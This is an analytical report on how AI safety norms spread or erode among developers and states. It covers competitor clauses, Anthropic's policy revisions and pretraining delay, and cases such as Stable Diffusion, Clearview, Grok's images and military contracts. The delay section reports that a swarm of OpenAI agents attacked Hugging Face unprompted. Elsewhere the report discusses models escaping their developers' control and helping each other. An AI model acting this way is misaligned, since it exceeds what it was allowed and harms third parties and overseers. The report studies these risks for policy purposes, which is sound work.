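The spread of state guidance on AI in schools is a case of Galton's problem, in which a shared cause may look like influence. According to *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), Oregon published the first such guidance in August 2023. California followed in September, and 33 more states and Puerto Rico have since done so. But pupils everywhere had been able to use ChatGPT since late 2022, so Oregon may only have been the quickest to respond to it.

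Committees raise a similar problem. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states that have set up committees to study AI, and cites earlier research finding that states with these committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Committees give officials a good opportunity to learn from other states, but legislators who already want to regulate AI are probably also the ones who set them up.

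Few of these bills resemble Utah's waiver. About 30% of those that Pham and colleagues collected mainly set up task forces, and many others restrict deepfakes or impose duties on companies that use AI. Studies of legislation also miss cases where a company loosens a norm by selling something that no law mentions.

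## Do AI developers loosen safety rules because rivals do?

AI companies write many of their own rules, and several have published the circumstances in which they would relax them. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some frameworks include a *competitor clause*, which lets the developer loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. A company with such a clause has announced that it may follow a permissive outlier, so these clauses are a good place to look for the race that the second view predicts.

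### What the clauses allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), at least six of them compare their own risk with that of rivals' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The comparison uses *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what exists without it. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, a developer's strict safeguards may protect nobody.

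The clauses differ in how easily a company can use them. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures, or was about to. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI set stricter conditions in April 2025. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has already built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and conclude that loosening its own would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

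Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September but kept the option of securing a model less strictly if the model is no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. Meta treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without that model. Read literally, this test might never classify a model as critical if another company had already built the same dangerous capability, though Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools already available, which could include rivals' models.

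OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival limits how far it can loosen its safeguards. If two companies each make that promise, neither can use the other's safeguards to justify weaker ones. But both can still loosen theirs in response to a third company that made no such promise. If their safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and the third company releases a comparable model rated 2, both may drop to just above 2.

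The clauses spread within months. Anthropic adopted its broad version in October 2024, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. A shared deadline partly explains the timing, which might otherwise look like copying. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies had promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI also attached conditions that Anthropic had not, whereas a company competing to be lenient would have removed conditions.

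### Can a company tell that a rival is laxer?

To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to make three judgments, and Williams and colleagues think each of them is very difficult.

Before loosening its safety rules in response to a rival, a developer must judge whether the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. What companies publish about their models may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that don't match other companies' tests.

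Before a developer loosens its safety rules in response to a rival, it must judge whether the rival's safeguards are really weaker. This is difficult because companies keep some safeguards secret, and a model's behavior won't reveal everything its developer did before release.

A developer that underestimates a rival's safeguards may loosen its own, which gives the next developer a reason to do the same. Overestimating a rival's safeguards does less harm, because the developer keeps its own. If several developers are making the comparison, the first to loosen is likely to be the one that most underestimates the others' safeguards, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

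Finally, the developer must judge that loosening its safeguards won't raise the total risk by much. For deliberate misuse, that holds only if bad actors know about the rival's laxer model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions hold and think the third is unlikely to.

The risk of accidents grows with the number of users. Suppose a lax rival has 10 million users and one in 100,000 is seriously harmed, or 100 people. A second company has 90 million users and better safeguards, and one in a million is harmed, or 90 people. If the second company loosens its safeguards to match its rival's, 900 of its users are harmed and the total rises from 190 to 1,000. Its product is then no more dangerous than the rival's, but it has nine times as many users. This objection applies best to harms such as bad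 health advice or encouragement of suicide, but the clauses mainly concern catastrophes, where one determined person with access to the laxest model may matter more than millions of ordinary users.

The risk of losing control of an AI system grows with the number of lax models. If each has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two escapes is about 2%. Escaped models might also help each other.

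Williams and colleagues found nothing in the frameworks about how a company would make these judgments. There also seems to be no public record of a company verifying a rival's safeguards. The closest example is a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which Williams and colleagues mention only as the kind of collaboration that could support such a comparison.

Even if companies' judgments were perfect, comparing themselves with rivals would let the least responsible company set the standard for all of them. A single defector could lead many others to loosen their rules at once. In Granovetter's model of a riot, each person joins once a certain number of others have, and a company with a competitor clause has publicly declared that its threshold may be as low as one. Standards could also decline gradually. If six companies in turn each accept a change that raises total risk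 by 5%, the total rises by about 34%, though each could truthfully call its own contribution small.

Other industries also compare risks, but they rarely use a worse product as the benchmark, as a competitor clause does. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has killed more passengers.

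### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most useful case because it is the oldest of these frameworks and the company has published every version. In September 2023, Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, which set out safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Rivals' behavior could justify not pausing only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being on course to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would first consult governments. The October 2024 version replaced this exception with the much broader competitor clause.

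Anthropic also loosened some rules for reasons that had little to do with rivals. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that in May 2025 the company stopped requiring its third safety level to guard against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that insiders contributed little to the relevant dangers. But it announced the activation of that level eight days after the change, which suggests that its own approaching deadline may have mattered too.

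The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's promise to bring its models' risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would fall behind and no longer be able to do useful safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

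Anthropic changed its policy because it expected an outlier, before any outlier had forced it to. Similarly, in the precipice model, a strong team cuts its precautions in case a rival is close behind. Anthropic also said its old policy did not depend on what others did, although that policy had included the competitor clause for sixteen months.

Competition was one reason, and unclear evidence of danger was another. In an announcement on the same day, Anthropic (2026) reported that its danger thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and these trials take so long that better models are out before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing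 a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such weak evidence persuaded few of them.

Anthropic would also eventually need some safeguards that no single company could provide. RAND, a research organisation, judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic admitted that it could have made its higher safety levels easy to meet, but said this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

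Here Anthropic was learning from its own experience rather than a rival's. That explains why it wanted different thresholds, but not why it stopped promising to pause on its own, since a developer unsure whether its model is dangerous could just as well wait. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping that promise.

### Appendix A

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic says it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. That is firmer than the old clause, which would have let it lower them. But Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standards for more dangerous models if other developers don't.

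An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic will still hold back. Its two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which the July 2026 version defines as able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or likely to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold a year by Anthropic's measure of computing power and efficiency, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

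| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close to such a model | Adequate safeguards first, or no training or release | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | The same | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | May lower its own, while pressing for regulation | No promise to delay |
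| Anthropic can't tell how strong a rival's safeguards are | Its own stand unless it judges the rival's to be weaker | No promise to delay |

The last row shows that the burden of proof has moved. Anthropic used to need a reason to loosen its safety rules, but now it has to match its close rivals only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. Williams and colleagues explain why such evidence is scarce.

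But the appendix also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a rival's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without restoring its promise to pause alone. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The July version, 3.4, clarified that the threshold for highly capable models is not crossed if AI is speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing because of other obstacles. That version also reduced access to the complete risk reports on Anthropic's models from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, a change Anthropic attributed to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

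### Is a conditional promise better than none?

Critics can argue that the new promises apply when they are easiest to keep. A company has little to lose by waiting when it has a long lead or when its rivals are all being careful. The promises lapse when a rival is close and careless, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also gave up its old commitment before anyone had tested it, so nobody knows how much business it would have lost by pausing.

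Weakening a safeguard also carries risks for the company. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer that once recognised a danger and guarded against it will find it hard to argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable. Arguing that users could have suffered the same harm with a rival's model might not help either. If a worker develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it, some courts hold every mine liable. The company could also lose public trust if people notice the change.

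Defenders of conditional promises can reply that an unconditional promise gives rivals no reason to be careful. In the payoff table for the race, a firm that always refuses to offer the risky feature earns 1 when its rival offers it, and the rival earns 4. If both firms instead promise to refuse for as long as the other does, and each can see what the other is doing, a firm that offers the feature first soon earns 2 instead of 3. Anthropic similarly writes that commitments like those in its appendix may help avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom. A pause that only gives the lead to a careless company could also leave the world less safe.

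Anthropic's defenders can also point to the risk reports it now publishes every three to six months. The company must disclose in them when a model poses a significant danger, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. Outsiders can therefore see when Anthropic uses competition as a reason, which is more than they can see at a company that quietly lowers its standards.

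The game the defenders describe works only if rivals make a similar promise and can check each other's safeguards. They mostly can't do that now, so the critics are more convincing about what the appendix will do in practice. The critics' case would be much weaker if outsiders verified safeguards at several companies.

### Have stricter rules spread as well?

Anthropic intended its policy to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safeguards, and it considers this part of the plan a success. OpenAI published a framework before the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Some companies also built bioweapons filters similar to Anthropic's. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act then began to require the most advanced developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has an interest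 in claiming this influence, but GovAI also describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules.

OpenAI acted too soon to have learned from the results of Anthropic's policy, which was only months old and had not yet stopped a model. It was more likely imitating Anthropic or competing for a good reputation. Legislators had more to learn from, because by 2025 they could read several companies' frameworks and see that publishing one was feasible. The Seoul pledge, which governments had asked for, also explains some of the spread.

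The practice of writing and publishing a framework spread, while the promise to stop weakened. Publishing a framework puts a company at little disadvantage, and a law that requires every rival to publish one removes even that. A company that stops could lose its place among the leaders.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also strengthen safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did this, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is Winter's argument about company law, with employees in place of investors. But Amodei gives no examples of a practice that spread this way, and he admits that commercial competition also drives a race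 to the bottom.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. Amodei concedes that being ahead helps Anthropic raise rivals' standards but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that even the best standards this race would produce are far too low to justify the extra speed.

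### The delay of November 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, partly because of an incident that July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, and that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. This is the clearest sign of learning from a rival among these companies, and Amodei learned to be more careful.

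He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, without waiting for rivals to do the same. By November the evaluators had started work, and the White House had advocated similar steps across the industry in an accord on superintelligence. A team with access to several companies could compare their safeguards, which the competitor clauses provide no way to do.

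On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be half the lead of a company three months ahead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

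As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. AI increasingly helps build its successors, and the wait is meant to keep that process from speeding up too quickly.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these steps buy.

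| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| Wait of 60–90 days for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two points |

These are medians from wide ranges. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the first figure is slightly too low. It is small because other research continues while pretraining waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is not independent support. They explain that researchers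 keep using the previous model during a wait, and that it is only slightly worse.

Most critics of the delay think it doesn't go far enough. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. Lifland calls the November essay a step in the right direction but would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown. When Anthropic made smaller changes to its pace in September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. His criticism also applies to the new delay, which Anthropic adopted voluntarily and could end at will.

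Six weeks of extra work on security might prevent a theft even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. The estimates also weaken the competitive case against matching the delay, because if six weeks sets a company back by only a few days, its rivals can delay too without falling far behind. Investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after the company listed on the stock market. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may just have agreed that the delay would do the company little harm.

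It is too early to say whether a rival will match Anthropic. Mowshowitz wrote on 2 December that OpenAI also wants to pace development, but that is not the same as postponing a training run. Amodei noted in September that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, so for now each may have to decide alone. Outsiders rarely know when a company had planned to start training, so a rival could match Anthropic without anyone noticing, or falsely claim to have done so.

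## AI products that one firm offered and rivals refused

A company's products show how it responds to an outlier more clearly than its safety framework does, because they reflect decisions it has already made. Four cases since 2020 involve image generation, face search, sexual content and military work. These famous cases are a biased sample, because few people write about cases where one firm offers something its rivals have refused and little happens as a result.

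### Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates its first release to March 2022, when 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users could try it. Everyone else had to join a waiting list. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) attributes the slow start to concerns about misuse. Google was stricter with a similar model, Imagen. It published a paper on Imagen in May but released neither the model nor a public demonstration.

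Stability AI, then a little-known start-up, gave its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to just over a thousand researchers in August 2022. It did much the same job as DALL-E 2 but lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures or producing very offensive content (ETCentric, *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, 2022). On 22 August Stability released it in full to the public, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home (Willison, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, 2022). The licence forbade various harmful uses, but Stability couldn't see what people did on their own computers.

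OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September, 37 days later. OpenAI (2022) said that learning from real-world use had improved its safety systems, making its filters better at rejecting requests for sexual and violent images and giving it new ways to detect misuse.

OpenAI had started to widen access to DALL-E before Stability released Stable Diffusion, although the timing might suggest that it was reacting to Stability. In April it was admitting 1,000 people a week, a rate at which a million would have taken 19 years. On 20 July, a month before the public could download Stable Diffusion, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people over the coming weeks. This was a much bigger step than the one in September, by which time more than 1.5 million people were already using DALL-E.

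The July date doesn't rule out competition as a reason, though. Midjourney, another image generator, had opened to the public on 12 July, and OpenAI could have seen others coming. Better filters explain how OpenAI could drop its waitlist safely, but not why it did so in September instead of the following spring. An outsider would need to know what date OpenAI had in mind before August to separate the effect of competition from that of better filters.

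OpenAI's handling of its safeguards is more informative, because companies under competitive pressure tend to trim them. OpenAI relaxed one rule in September by letting users upload and edit photographs of real people's faces, again citing better safeguards. But it kept its filters and kept the model on its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and cut people off. This didn't change when it gave outside developers access that November (OpenAI, *DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022). So if OpenAI was following Stability, it did so by letting more people use the product, while giving up hardly any control. Google was slower and more cautious still, announcing in November that the public could try Imagen in an app that made only a couple of kinds of picture.

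Stability soon moved closer to its peers' policies. It filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, released that November, and many users complained. They could keep using the first version, since a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Others had begun building unfiltered tools on that version.

Getty Images and several artists sued Stability over the pictures it had trained on, but no government punished it for releasing a generator without filters.

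### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the web without asking permission. A police officer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. Years earlier, in 2011, Google's then chairman Eric Schmidt said that Google had developed face recognition of this kind and decided to withhold it.

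The New York Times made Clearview famous in January 2020. That June, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed it. Amazon later extended its ban indefinitely.

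When they withdrew, the three companies cited racial bias, mass surveillance and the lack of a law. They had been selling software that compares a face with photographs the customer already holds, a milder product than Clearview's. The Clearview story and the protests came in the same half-year, so the dates can't show how much either contributed to the withdrawals. They do show that Clearview's success did not draw the big firms into competing with it. Police sales were a tiny part of those firms' revenue and brought them bad publicity, whereas police were most of Clearview's business, and its largest potential competitors had just left.

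European regulators tried to stop Clearview with fines. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million for breaking data protection law, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. BABL AI's *noyb Files Criminal Complaint Against Clearview AI Over Mass Facial Recognition Violations* puts the total at around €100 million. Fortune (2024) reports that France fined Clearview again in May 2023 because it hadn't paid the first fine, and that the Dutch regulator threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. According to BABL AI, the Austrian privacy group noyb says that Clearview has ignored the European authorities and carried on. Clearview has appealed only the British fine, according to Daily Research News.

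Regulators also differed in how strictly they enforced the law. In 2023, Austria's regulator found that Clearview had broken the same law, but it only ordered the company to delete one complainant's data. It imposed no fine or ban, as Biometric Update's *Clearview has a regulatory friend in Austria* reports.

Clearview could ignore fines that a larger company would have paid or fought, because the Brussels effect works only on companies that want to sell to Europeans. Clearview told the Dutch regulator that it served only intelligence and investigation agencies outside the EU. It collects images of Europeans' faces but sells its service elsewhere, so European governments have no sales to threaten. The AI Act's ban on scraping faces has the same weakness. European law has been better at controlling buyers, as when Sweden fined its own police in 2021 for using Clearview.

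noyb has since gone after the people who run the company. It filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, and Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) notes that Austrian law could expose Clearview's executives to jail. The Dutch regulator was also looking at whether it could fine the managers personally, according to PPC Land. This might work better than fining the company, since an executive may want to visit Europe even if the company doesn't want to sell there. But a complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and they can decline.

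To settle a lawsuit in 2022, Clearview agreed not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States. Government agencies could still buy access, and US Customs and Border Protection signed up for a year in February 2026. Six years after the public learned of Clearview, the company still operates, but its kind of product has not become normal among large firms. Its closest equivalent, PimEyes, sells face search to the general public. PimEyes can't have been copying Clearview, because it began in 2017, when hardly anyone had heard of Clearview.

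### Grok's images and OpenAI's adult mode

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers users on his social network, X. TechSpot contrasts Grok's "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails with ChatGPT, which had refused sexual material since its launch. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users got Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent.

X first responded by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to a statement from the start of January quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). About a week later it limited the image tool to paying subscribers. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, called this "not a solution", according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized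 AI images*. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, 10 January, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, Ofcom (2026) reported, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, after the Philippines had also imposed a temporary ban (Reuters, 2026). Once the Commission opens an investigation, national regulators in the EU can no longer act on the same suspected breaches, according to the law firm RPC in *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

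X gave way in about two weeks, whereas Clearview has held out for years. X has millions of users in the countries that objected, and Ofcom can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or ask a court to have internet providers block it. The threat alone was enough, since no penalty had been imposed by the autumn. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with no findings. Ofcom had earlier found that accounts of unverified age could sometimes reach pornography on X. It got the company to fix the fault and then narrowed the case to illegal content.

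The scandal exposed a gap in British law. In February, Ofcom (2026) described the limits of the Online Safety Act's coverage of AI chatbots. The law firm Katten explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites, and it can't generate pornography. Ofcom could act on Grok's images because people shared them on a social network. It might have had more trouble if a standalone app had made the same images.

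Rules became stricter afterwards. The EU banned AI systems that make such images, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Some tightening had begun earlier. In May 2025, before anyone complained about Grok, the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish such images in the United States. The scandal probably sped up a change that legislators already wanted.

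In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults starting that December. xAI had launched its Spicy mode a few months earlier, so OpenAI may have been responding to competitive pressure. If so, it adopted a narrower version of xAI's permission and added its own condition, the age check.

OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult-content feature twice, first until early 2026, and shelved it that March without launching it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from all three groups. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI said it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. TechSpot reports that the company was refocusing on other products.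 Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found in September that the plan still had no launch date and the old restrictions still applied.

Grok's troubles with faked images of people who never consented may have made OpenAI's investors more nervous, but OpenAI's stated worry was the effect of such chats on willing adults. If Grok had been taking large numbers of paying customers from ChatGPT, the investors would presumably have pushed for the launch. Instead, they seem to have thought that offering the feature would cost more than refusing.

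### Military work

Until 2024 the main AI developers avoided working with armed forces. They were a cautious minority, since older suppliers such as Microsoft and Palantir had sold software to the Pentagon for years. The developers changed their rules on military work within 13 months of one another.

| Company | Earlier rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use | January 2024: dropped the general ban but kept one on developing weapons |
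| Anthropic | No exceptions for intelligence agencies | Mid-2024: let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence |
| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | November 2024: opened them to US national security agencies and their contractors |
| Google | A 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks accepted norms | February 2025: dropped the pledge |

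OpenAI went first, but that alone doesn't show that it caused the others to act. Google's executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Meta acted days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built on Llama. The war in Ukraine, rivalry with China and the prospect of selling to the Pentagon affected all four companies at once. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

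Anthropic then stopped loosening its restrictions. The Pentagon had begun using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and DW notes that Anthropic was at first the only AI firm cleared for confidential military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and would accept no restrictions.

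On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

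Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule and relied largely on existing law for the two limits, while Anthropic had asked for limits that didn't depend on the law.

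Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different legal powers, and the courts ruled in opposite ways. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August. Lin wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that part of the reasoning was that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

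In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job and that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted in Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law concerns suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, and its history concerns hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

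On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

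The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But a military that depends on a supplier needs to know that the supplier won't withhold the product from a lawful operation. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, as Judge Lin said the government could, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the armed forces.

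Invented figures show why the wider ban matters to other AI companies. Suppose a developer earns 1 from the Pentagon and 4 from customers who are also defence contractors, and values keeping its limits at 2, for the sake of its staff, its reputation or its conscience. If refusing to drop those limits costs it only the Pentagon contract, it refuses. If refusing also costs it the contractors' business, it drops the limits, because it would otherwise lose 5 to keep something worth 2.

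Winning in court would not restore Anthropic's military work. MeriTalk notes that Lin's ruling didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The department had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, and Constantin reports that it had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work by September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes early deployments of rival models tuned for military use. In June, a presidential memo also barred all suppliers, including those that had never argued with the Pentagon, from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves.

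One buyer, not a rival, set this norm by offering several sellers the same terms, replacing the one that refused, and then writing the terms down for all of them. In diffusion terms, this is coercion mixed with some competition, since the threat to Anthropic was credible only because others were willing to take its place. The coercion hasn't worked on Anthropic, which kept its two limits and went on to list on the stock market in November. Developers with less money may still conclude from Anthropic's experience that refusing is too risky.

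### Which firms followed, and why

| Case | What peers did | How soon | Reason they gave | How the law reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | OpenAI opened access but kept control of its model | 37 days | Better safeguards | Lawsuits over training data |
| Clearview AI | Three big firms withdrew from police sales | Five months | Civil rights, no federal law | European fines, which Clearview mostly ignored |
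| Grok's images | OpenAI shelved a milder plan | About two months after regulators acted | Research needed, other priorities | Blocks within days, stricter rules within a year |
| Military work | Most developers dropped their bans | 13 months | National security, competition with China | Two courts split over punishing a firm that refused |

Military work is the clearest case of peers moving towards the permissive position, and Stable Diffusion is a possible one. Peers kept away from face search for the police and from adult modes. The amount of money firms stood to lose by refusing separates the two groups fairly well. Millions of people wanted image generators, and the Pentagon could take a large contract to a competitor. Face search for the police earned the big firms very little, and OpenAI's investors didn't want the adult mode.

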